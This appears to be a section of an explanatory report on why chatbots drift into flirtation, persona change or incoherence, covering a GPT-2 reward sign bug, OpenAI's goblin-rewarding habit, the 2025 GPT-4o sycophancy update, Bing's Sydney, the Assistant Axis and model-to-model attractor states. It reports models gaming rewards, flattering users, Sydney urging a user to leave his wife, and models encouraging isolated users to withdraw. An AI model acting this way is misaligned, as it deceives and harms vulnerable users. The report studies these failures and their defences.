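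### How a sign error produced nothing but explicit text

During this work, someone at OpenAI introduced a bug while reorganising the code. Ziegler and colleagues report that the model, which was supposed to learn to write happy continuations, quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

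Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if the mood was happy, so the reward model learned to give them very low scores. The bug then made the lowest scores the target, which led the fine-tuned model to produce explicit text.

That alone doesn't explain why the model wrote fluent pornography rather than gibberish. The explanation depends on which signs the bug flipped, and the paper's wording on this needs careful reading. It reports that the bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually produce incoherent text, and that the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. If "the reward" meant only $r$, flipping each sign once would give $-r + \beta \cdot \text{KL}$. This objective rewards the model for moving away from natural language, so it should have produced gibberish.

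The account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of $R$. Flipping $R$ gives $-r + \beta \cdot \text{KL}$, and flipping the penalty's own sign as well gives $-r - \beta \cdot \text{KL}$, which penalises KL again. Maximising this fits the paper's description of a model that "optimized for negative sentiment while still regularizing towards natural language". This is a reconstruction, because the paper doesn't include the faulty formula, but flipping each term only once would reward KL, which contradicts the result.

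Two invented continuations illustrate the difference. Suppose the excerpt is "The baker locked the shop and walked home." Continuation A is a fluent, sexually explicit sentence, and the reward model scores it $-3$. Continuation B is "lamp lamp easily the of seven!", which scores $-1$ because raters would dislike it but their instructions didn't mention it specifically. The original model would occasionally write something like A, so a modest change makes it common, and its log ratio is 10. The original model would practically never write B, so B's log ratio is 60. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL terms are 1 for A and 6 for B.

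| Objective | A (fluent, explicit) | B (gibberish) | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r - \beta \cdot \text{KL}$, as intended | $-3 - 1 = -4$ | $-1 - 6 = -7$ | Neither |
| $-r + \beta \cdot \text{KL}$ | $3 + 1 = 4$ | $1 + 6 = 7$ | Gibberish |
| $-r - \beta \cdot \text{KL}$, as in the accident | $3 - 1 = 2$ | $1 - 6 = -5$ | Fluent explicit text |

Under the intended objective, a cheerful continuation that scores 2 and has the same log ratio as A would get $2 - 1 = 1$ and beat both. Under $-r + \beta \cdot \text{KL}$, the model can keep increasing the objective by writing ever less likely strings. Under $-r - \beta \cdot \text{KL}$, it does best with text that raters would hate but the original model could plausibly have written.

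A KL penalty preserves grammar much better than subject matter, so it leaves plenty of room for this. For the happiness task, the researchers normally adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the average KL at about 10. If a model starts writing only one kind of text but keeps the original relative probabilities within it, its KL is the negative logarithm of that text's original share. At a KL of 10, a kind of text that originally made up one in 22,000 continuations can become everything the model writes.

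The accident is the clearest demonstration that reward training can make a fluent model produce sexual text whatever the prompt. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives a shorter account of it. Neither account includes sample outputs from the faulty run, and both describe explicit sex rather than flirtation. The fault also affected all of the model's output, so a chatbot that flirts in one conversation out of a thousand probably wasn't trained with a flipped sign.

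Reward training can produce odd habits even without a bug. In the same project, OpenAI trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters were told to penalise inaccuracy, but they were not told to penalise copying. The models copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news articles and 71% of the time for Reddit posts. Raters still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases for news articles and 96% for Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters checked for copying to get through the work quickly, and that the models learned to copy as a result.

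### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much later and stranger case, which involved far more users. It explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, although it thinks the habit may have begun earlier. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

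A large percentage rise can still leave a word rare, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. Mentions then rose more sharply with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they came mostly from people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. The remaining 97.5% of responses contained the other 33.3%, so the number of mentions per response was higher under Nerdy by a factor of

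$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

This counts every mention, so a reply that mentions goblins five times counts five times. The factor alone doesn't show that training was responsible, because the system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may well talk more about fantasy games.

Stronger evidence came from the training itself. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, but even a small advantage can add up when training repeats it over a very large number of outputs.

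OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread to replies without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In a made-up example, if Nerdy replies went from 40 mentions per thousand to 80, replies to users who hadn't asked for a nerdy chatbot might have gone from 0.5 per thousand to 1. The second increase is tiny in absolute terms, but it affects far more people.

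OpenAI also describes how a verbal habit can reinforce itself. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful outputs happen to mention goblins, so the model starts mentioning them more often. Developers then reuse some of its outputs as examples for further fine-tuning, which teaches the model that goblins are normal. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

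OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, both overall and with Nerdy responses excluded. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions, which explains the leaked line "Never talk about goblins".

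A reward can amplify a word only if the model already produces it sometimes, and OpenAI doesn't explain why this playful style favoured goblins over other creatures. Readers who discussed the report online raised the same objection. One suggested that the models had picked up the word from an influential blogger who called GPT-5 his "Research Goblin", but withdrew the idea on learning that people had noticed goblin mentions months before that post. The habit may have started by chance, with the model using "goblin" slightly more than other playful words and training then amplifying the difference. The evidence about how the habit grew doesn't depend on how it started.

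OpenAI says the least about the complaints of overfamiliarity, which are the part of its account closest to flirtation. Its figures cover creature words, and it doesn't say whether any of the users meant that the model had flirted with them, or whether the Nerdy reward also made the model act more familiar toward them.

Research on creative writing has found similar tics. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models with a reward model built from people's preferences and added penalties for bad habits as they appeared. It added a penalty for unprompted comments on the text's own style at training step 62, and one for treating the world as a metaphor for human emotion at step 85. The method dropped some penalties and later had to restore them. A developer would have had trouble listing such specific habits in advance.

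### Training a model to be warm

Many developers want their chatbots to be friendly, and friendliness may lead to flirtation. The most careful experiments on training chatbots to be friendly come from the Oxford Internet Institute. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tuned five models to be warmer. The models ranged from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

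The researchers took real conversations that ChatGPT users had donated and used a classifier to remove sexual and other unsafe material. They sampled equally from six kinds of request, including creative ones, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 model replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style while keeping its factual content. Its instructions, included in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use caring, personal language, an inclusive "we", and the tone one would use with a trusted friend. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version.

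Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, where the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user's question included a false belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France, and was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad.

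Fine-tuning can damage a model in general ways, and narrow fine-tuning can even make it incoherent, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues also tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, ranging from 3 points more to 13 points fewer. The warm models also performed about as well as the originals on most tests of general ability and refused harmful requests at similar rates. The warm style is therefore the most likely cause of their extra mistakes. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

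The experiments did not measure flirtation. The closest measure was the warmth score, which used GPT-2 to estimate whether a reply was more likely to follow "My friend said" or "The stranger said". The four warm relationships were friend, lover, mentor and idol, so a reply that sounded like a lover could have raised the score, but the combined score doesn't show whether any did. The training data also excluded sexual conversations, which makes this a milder test than tuning on romantic chats, as a companion app might do.

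The researchers could check this with fairly little work. To measure warmth, they had every model answer 1,500 held-out prompts, drawn equally from the same six kinds of request, so about 250 were creative. They could count the romantic lines in the creative replies from before and after the warmth training. Finding none in a warm model's 250 replies would rule out a rate above about 1.2% with 95% confidence. This check would miss rare cases but catch a large effect.

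### Rewarding what users approve of

Companies also train their models on user feedback, and this went wrong for OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, which reached all users on 25 April, made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

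The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no test that removed the changes one at a time.

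The problem got past several checks. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. User trials could also miss unprompted flirtation. If most people never see it and some of those who do enjoy it, the average rating may hardly change.

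OpenAI's account contains nothing about flirtation, and the same reward could increase or decrease it. A lonely user may give a thumbs-up to an affectionate reply, while someone who wanted help with a ghost story may give the same reply a thumbs-down. What the model learns depends on how many users of each kind rate replies and on whether it can use the conversation to distinguish between them. Fewer users dislike flattery than flirtation, so a reward that increased flattery in 2025 wouldn't necessarily have increased flirtation.

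### From tuning to flirtation

Only the GPT-2 accident directly links a known tuning fault to sexual text that the prompts hadn't called for. AI Dungeon provides the next strongest evidence. Walton's choice of stories very probably put particular characters into the game, and Latitude's admission makes it likely that the stories also contributed to the game's turns toward sexual content. How much the base model contributed is unknown. The Replika reviews add little evidence because they don't connect the rise in complaints to a change in training.

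The evidence from the goblins, the warm models and the GPT-4o update applies to flirtation only by analogy. The goblin analogy is the strongest, because OpenAI traced a specific habit to a specific reward and found the habit in conversations where the reward didn't apply. For flirtation to spread the same way, some reward would have to score flirtatious replies above similar replies without flirtation, and the resulting habit would have to reach users who never chose an affectionate persona. Both are possible, but no published audit shows either. The analogy from warmth is weaker, because a friend can be very warm without flirting, and a model could learn that distinction as easily as miss it.

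Tuning can also suppress flirtation, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals in Lai's tests suggest. Whether it suppresses or encourages flirtation depends on the developer's training examples and rewards, which outsiders almost never see.

A developer could easily adapt OpenAI's audit of the Nerdy reward to study flirtation. It could collect many replies to the same harmless creative prompts, separate those that contain endearments or advances from those that don't, and compare their scores under every reward used in training. It could then track how often endearments and advances appear as training proceeds, with and without a companion-style system prompt. If a reward consistently gave higher scores to the flirtatious replies, and they also became more common without the companion prompt, the link between rewards and flirtation would have direct support instead of resting on an analogy with the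 goblin case.

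## How a model's character drifts during a long conversation

Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from the Assistant persona during a conversation. Training sets the model's initial probabilities, but its later replies also depend on everything the user and the model have already written, so a small change of tone on either side can build up.

Suppose a user asks for a ghost story, and the narrator calls the reader "my dear". The user answers in the same playful voice. The model's input now contains two affectionate lines, which makes a third more likely. Nobody has asked for romance, and each message is only slightly warmer than the one before.

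Whether such a slip grows or fades depends on how much of it each exchange passes on. Let $x_0$ be the initial distance from the model's usual tone, and suppose that every exchange multiplies the distance by a factor $g$. After $n$ exchanges it is

$$x_n = g^n x_0$$

After seven exchanges, less than half of the slip is left if $g = 0.9$, and it has almost doubled if $g = 1.1$. Real conversations are much less regular than this, but in the formula, the tone can't escalate if the user and the model merely copy each other, because $g$ is then at most 1. One of them has to exaggerate the tone a little, either a user who encourages the affection or a model that tends to answer more warmly than it was addressed.

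### Two hours with Sydney

The most famous example of drift is the Bing chatbot's declaration of love in February 2023. Roose described the conversation a year later in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*. The *New York Times* had assigned him to test the chatbot, Sydney, which ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. He sat down with it on Valentine's Day, planning to ask about its capabilities. Over two hours the conversation turned to Jungian psychology, and he asked Sydney about its "shadow self", the side of a personality that a person keeps hidden. Sydney answered with dark desires and eventually told him he should leave his wife and be with it.

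By this account, Roose never asked for a declaration of love, and a search assistant's role doesn't call for one, so the flirtation was strictly unprompted. But his questions probably contributed a great deal, because they invited the model to write a character with a secret self and forbidden wishes. In the novels and film scripts that a model learns from, such a character often goes on to confess something, commonly love.

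Microsoft wrote on its Bing blog that week that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or lead it away from the intended tone. The company thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. Both explanations fit what happened to Roose, but a single conversation can't separate them. We don't know whether the declaration would have come sooner if he had asked about the shadow self in his first message, or whether it would have come at all if he had spent the two hours planning a holiday.

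Microsoft then added new guardrails, and other companies made their chatbots blander too. Roose tested dozens of them over the following year, found nothing close to Sydney, and complained that they were boring. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that developers could suppress this sort of behaviour fairly quickly once they had a reason to.

### Finding the Assistant inside a model

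A transcript can show that a chatbot's tone has changed, but not whether the model's internal state has changed. *The Assistant Axis* measured internal changes in three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and texts written in the voices of different characters tend to produce points in different regions.

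To map these regions, the researchers wrote a list of 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model checked the replies and discarded those that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one point for each role. They also had each model answer the same questions without an assigned role, which gave a point for the default Assistant.

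The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the fully played roles to the default Assistant. As a check, the researchers also found the direction along which the role points differed most, without using the Assistant's position. The two directions were similar in each model's middle layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means identical. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at the Assistant end of this second direction, and bards, tricksters and ghosts were at the other. In Gemma, "romantic" was among the five roles furthest from the Assistant end.

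The researchers then tested whether the axis affects behaviour by shifting activations along it while the models wrote. The models took on other identities more readily when shifted away from the Assistant end. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but after such a shift it replied that it was born in São Paulo. A stronger shift made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

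To follow a conversation, one computes each reply's position as the dot product $\langle h, v \rangle$, where $h$ is the activation averaged over the reply and $v$ is the axis. The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A high value means the reply is near the Assistant end.

You can't tell from a low value which character has replaced the Assistant. In Qwen, the roles "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model answered harmful questions more often after playing the demon than after playing the angel. A chatbot that has drifted far from the Assistant might be flirting, prophesying or telling a good pirate story.

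### Which conversations drifted

The researchers simulated conversations in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each domain, they invented five users with backstories and 20 topics per user, which gave 100 conversations per domain of up to 15 turns each. A stronger model played the user. The models under test had no system prompt, so they were not assigned a persona.

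Therapy and philosophy conversations drifted furthest from the Assistant persona, while coding and writing conversations moved slightly but stayed within its normal range. The pattern held for all three models, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. This counts against blaming creative prompts as such, because if creative work generally pulled models away from the Assistant persona, the writing conversations should have drifted too.

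However, help with writing includes a lot of editing, and an average can hide differences between requests. When the researchers grouped individual user messages by meaning, requests to refine a draft were among those that kept the models near the Assistant end, while requests for a particular authorial voice were among those that moved them away. One user, for example, wanted a text to feel "rougher, more ironic" and to hint at spiritualism. The other messages that moved the models away pressed them to reflect on how they work, demanded to know what their experiences were like, or disclosed something painful. Role-play is more like writing in a particular voice than like editing, and the experiment had no domain for it. A model asked to play a pirate should leave the Assistant end, so the interesting question for role-play is whether the model stays in the pirate character.

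The researchers conclude from the same data that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written, which complicates the idea that a slip grows by itself. From the meaning of the user's latest message alone, they could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

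That conclusion is probably right, though the test is a bit weaker than it looks because it didn't include the model's previous position as a rival predictor. The user's latest message is also partly a response to earlier replies, so it carries some of the conversation's history. If a chatbot writes something tender and the user answers tenderly, the user's message will predict the next tender reply very well, even though the chatbot was tender first.

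In one conversation, a model did return to the Assistant. The user began by telling Qwen to play a broker who traded in inside information, and Qwen's position on the axis dropped. It dropped further when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for practical explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these explanations, Qwen was back in the Assistant's range. It had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the samples. In terms of the formula, ordinary questions can push $g$ below 1.

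The conversation closest to flirtation was between Llama and a simulated user who was growing attached to it. Llama first described its purpose as providing assistance. Later, as its position on the axis slowly fell, it told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before." Qwen promised another isolated user, "I will be with you forever." Neither exchange was sexual, and in both the user had opened up emotionally first. The replies were dangerous because both models encouraged users in serious distress to withdraw from other people.

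### Keeping a model near the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* also tested a way to limit drift, called activation capping. While the model writes, the software checks the position of the activations at certain layers and corrects any that fall below a chosen minimum $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 10, a token at position 12 stays where it is, because the difference is positive and the minimum is therefore 0. For a token at position 7, the minimum is $-3$, so the software adds $3v$ and brings the position up to 10. The method doesn't change any other direction in the activations, so in principle the content of the reply can stay the same while its character moves back towards the Assistant.

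The researchers collected the positions of a large set of replies, some by the default Assistant and some in character, and found that a minimum at the 25th percentile, roughly the Assistant's own average, worked best. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get around the models' safety training. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't suffer, and a few rose slightly. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages, the capped models pointed the isolated users towards other people.

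These results may overstate the method's benefits a little, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations of layers and minimums using the same kinds of measurement. None of the tests asked for a story, so they don't show whether the method harms fiction. Holding a model near "consultant" and "reviewer" could easily make its villains sound like consultants. The capped Qwen still accepted the role of the broker, so capping doesn't rule out role-play altogether. The method requires access to a model's internals, and the researchers didn't test it on the largest commercial models or on models trained to reason before they answer.

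### Where debates end up

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from one known point, but not whether the model's long conversations tend to end up in the same place. An attractor state is a style or theme that long conversations repeatedly settle into, whatever the opening topic.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractor states in debates between models. They chose 20 controversial topics, including zoos, the death penalty and Pokémon GO. For each topic, they assigned a supporter and an opponent and let them exchange 20 turns. The two sides were copies of the same model in some debates and different models in others. Another program turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. Ko and Geiping then subtracted the topic's average from each list, so the result reflected how a model argued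 more than what the debate was about.

When copies of the same model debated each other, the replies of different models started out close together and moved apart over the 20 turns. Ko and Geiping measured how distinct each model's final replies were by taking their average squared distance from the nearest other model's final replies and dividing it by the model's own spread. They treat any score above 1 as a sign that a model ends up in a region of its own. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

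That threshold is too low. The average squared distance between two groups of points is the sum of both groups' spreads and the squared distance between their centres. If $W(A)$ and $W(B)$ are the spreads of models $A$ and $B$, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are their centres, the score works out as

$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

This score can never fall below 1. Two models whose final replies had the same distribution would score 2, so Nemotron's 1.50 doesn't show separation. Gemini Flash's 4.08 is also less impressive than it seems. The published spreads imply that about 1.99 of it came from the replies of its nearest neighbour, GPT-4o mini, being twice as spread out as Gemini's, and only about 1.09 from a gap between the two centres.

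The other checks better support the case for attractors. Repeating some debates with different random seeds led to similar regions, and so did replacing the two sides with neutral "discussants". The models also had recognisable habits. A separate model scored the replies from 0 to 1 on several traits. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself much more than the others (0.33, against 0.12 for Qwen 3.5, the next highest). Grok agreed with its partner least (0.12), and Nemotron was intense and agreeable (0.84 on each).

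Some habits passed from one model to another. Models that debated Claude Haiku commented on the conversation more than they did with copies of themselves, and partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. GPT-4.1 nano changed the most. On average, its final replies moved about two-thirds of the way from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, compared with about a quarter for Claude Haiku.

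A debate, though, has a fixed topic and two sides to defend, which leaves much less open than a creative prompt like "let's play a scene" does. The flattery that Ko and Geiping measured was non-romantic praise for the partner or the discussion. Their more general result, that models have their own habits in long exchanges and pick up some of their partner's, does carry over to creative conversations.

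### Two copies with nothing to do

When two copies of a model talk without a task, their conversation can settle into a recurring pattern, or attractor. Anthropic described one in the May 2025 system card, or safety report, for its Claude 4 models, and named it the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to Ko and Geiping's summary of that report, in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies began with philosophy, moved on to thanking each other, and finally exchanged little more than symbols.

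*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) repeated the experiment with seven models from six developers. Each model held five conversations of 60 messages with a copy of itself, beginning with "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the transcripts and assigned each to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. Four models settled in those two phases within the first half of the conversation: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. The pattern therefore isn't limited to Anthropic's models. One Gemini conversation ended with both copies writing only "[Presence.]".

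Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in the earlier phases, but some of their conversations still drifted a long way, in directions the scale doesn't measure. In one, two copies of Grok became absorbed in an imaginary lawsuit over a flood and were still working through its appeals at the end. The classification put this conversation in phase 1, "initialization", because its six phases only track movement towards bliss. GPT-4.1 nano invented a myth about a "First Weaver" and then discussed how to lay it out as a PDF.

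The instructions probably helped cause the spiritual bliss. They told both copies that they were AI agents with complete freedom to pursue anything that "calls to you", and to engage "authentically". But three models avoided the attractor. DeepSeek reliably reached it when the conversation opened with "Hello!", but stayed out of it for 60 messages in three conversations that had the same instructions and opened with an arithmetic problem. These results give reason to doubt Lopez-Sola and colleagues' suggestion that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself and not a particular model or prompt.

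These experiments are good evidence that a model's mild tendencies can take over an unguided conversation, where no task or person brings in something new. The mystical endings resemble the style that Llama and Gemma produced when the Assistant Axis researchers pushed them far from the Assistant, although nobody has measured the bliss conversations on that axis.

These conversations are not evidence of flirtation. Some of the language is affectionate, as when a copy of Qwen praised its partner's "tender clarity", but affection between two programs is very different from an advance towards a user. None of the six phases is about romance, and no human took part. This kind of drift did not make the models less safe, and most of those that had previously answered many harmful requests gave clearly safer replies afterwards. DeepSeek also became safer after talking about arithmetic, so the bliss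 may have contributed little to the change.

### Cold models that grew warmer

In the experiments so far, models began as the ordinary Assistant and drifted away from it. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, gave models a different style at the start to test whether it lasted. One system prompt told them to be cold, distant and machine-like, and another told them to be sarcastic and annoy the user while still giving sound advice. Both included three example dialogues. In a third condition, the models had no such prompt and used their default style.

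DeepSeek-V3 wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, spread evenly over entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Reani and colleagues ran the same scripts on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in every style, which produced 90,000 replies. DeepSeek-V3 was also given examples of human ratings and scored every reply, including its own, from 1 to 7 on several qualities. For the cold style, the qualities were empathic language and how human the reply seemed. For the sarcastic style, they were harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness.

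The table gives the average distance, in points on that scale, between a model's assigned style and its default style, early and late in the conversations.

| Model | Told to be sarcastic | Told to be cold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

All three models told to be cold grew warmer but kept most of their coldness. Late in the conversations, DeepSeek kept 72% of its early distance from its default, GPT-4o mini 81% and Gemini 85%. The sarcastic style faded much more in DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, while Gemini stayed almost as rude as at the start.

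The default style seems to have moved too, although Reani and colleagues describe the change as a regression to the default, which suggests that the trained personality was pulling the models back. DeepSeek's cold replies gained 0.82 points of warmth over 100 turns, while the gap between them and its default replies closed by 1.15 points. The remaining third of a point must have come mainly from the default replies becoming less warm. The same subtraction leaves about 0.2 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.3 for Gemini. So the two styles moved towards each other, though the cold one moved further.

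The user's messages were fixed in advance, so reactions to earlier replies could not have made the model warmer. The model may still have copied the user's emotional tone, because an anxious message about an illness may draw sympathy whatever the model's instructions. The cold style did fade about twice as fast in finance, medicine and mental health as in entertainment, the domain closest to creative conversation. In the longest conversations, the software also kept only a moving window of recent messages, so the earliest and coldest replies may have dropped out of the input and stopped serving as examples.

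The result shows that a model's style can shift against explicit instructions, without any encouragement from the user. Sympathy and a human manner are not flirtation, though, and the same caveat applies to the Oxford experiments on warmth training.

### Why drift goes in one direction and not another

Feedback can explain how a small change grows, but not why one model drifts into mysticism and another into talk of a lawsuit, or why cold models become warmer.

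One explanation is that the Assistant is a thinly written character. Ko and Geiping trace this idea to *The void*, a 2025 essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist. Developers have trained the Assistant to be helpful in many situations without settling what sort of being it is, so the model has to fill the gaps with patterns from its training text. This fits the Assistant Axis results well. The role of a coding helper is clear, but nobody has written how the character should respond when someone asks what a language model's experience is like, or asks about its shadow self, as Roose did. The explanation fits the cold models less well, because their character weakened even though it came with a detailed description and three examples.

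There is more direct evidence for mirroring. The user's latest message strongly predicted a model's position on the Assistant Axis, and models in debates picked up their partners' habits. Microsoft thought that Bing's chatbot did something similar. But mirroring alone can't move two copies of a model away from a neutral "Hello!", because each copy has only the other's neutral tone to mirror. According to Ko and Geiping, the blogger Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy may also return a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, which amounts to a $g$ just above 1. This would also explain why a conversation that opened with arithmetic didn't drift into bliss, because the copies had little gratitude or wonder to amplify.

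The remaining explanation is that models return to whatever style their training rewarded most. Raters tend to like warmth, and OpenAI's goblins showed that a rewarded habit can spread well beyond the setting where it was rewarded. This is the most obvious reason for cold and sarcastic models to soften. But training also rewards the Assistant persona, and models moved away from it in the therapy and philosophy conversations. Assigned styles may also fade partly because the instruction loses influence. *The Assistant Axis* cites earlier research in which models' attention to their system prompt declined as a conversation went on. The default style would then take over without any special pull towards warmth.

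These explanations are compatible, and all of them may have contributed to Sydney's behavior, but they lead to different predictions about unprompted flirtation. If mirroring is the main cause, a user who stays neutral through a long ghost story should rarely see it. If the main cause is an unfinished character, the risk should rise when the user stops discussing the story and starts asking the chatbot about its feelings. If training has rewarded affection, flirtation should appear even when the user stays neutral, and more often in companion apps than in office assistants.

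## Why output becomes incoherent

Sydney's declaration of love was grammatical, and most of the conversations that drifted stayed readable. Incoherent output is a different failure, and four faults can produce it. The software may pick a bad token by chance, or its settings may make bad picks common. A phrase may start repeating, which makes each further repetition more likely. Fine-tuning may have damaged the model. Or the software that runs the model may make arithmetic errors, even though the model itself is sound. The table gives invented examples of each fault, for a story that has reached "The keeper climbed the stairs and".

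| Fault | How the text might continue |
|---|---|
| Sampling | "lit the marmalade, which the ministry had banned since the eels" |
| Repetition | "climbed the stairs and climbed the stairs and climbed the stairs" |
| Fine-tuning damage | "honestly, as a keeper myself, ask me anything", or nothing at all |
| Serving software | "lit the สวัสดี before the storm", or "lit for planets often steel" |

The examples show only typical cases. Both a high sampling temperature and a broken server can produce word salad, so it is rarely possible to identify the cause from the text alone.

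### How one bad token spreads

One strange word becomes part of the model's input and makes further strange words more likely. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of starting an error the model never recovers from, about 63% of 1,000-token stories would fail. The real risk depends heavily on how often the model recovers. If it recovered from 19 of every 20 such errors, the chance of a permanent one would drop to 0.005% per token, and about 5% of the stories would fail. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an account of faults in the company's servers, mentions that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

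GPT-2 was much worse at staying coherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* used a 762-million-parameter version to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web document. When the model sampled from the full distribution, without excluding unlikely tokens, the text often became nonsensical. A news item about unicorns in the Andes became one about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", and a story about stranded whales introduced a creature called the "umidauda".

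"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" measured incoherence in GPT-2's output using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Human text scored 12.4 and the sampled text 22.7, so GPT-2 could predict people's writing better than its own. The paper attributes this to the "unreliable tail" of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get more probability than they should. Top-p sampling removes most of that tail. With $p = 0.95$, perplexity fell to 13.1, close to the human figure.

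*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why discarding low-probability tokens works. It proves that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token really could have come next. A simple cutoff may still discard good but unusual words, which presumably matters more in a poem than in a recipe.

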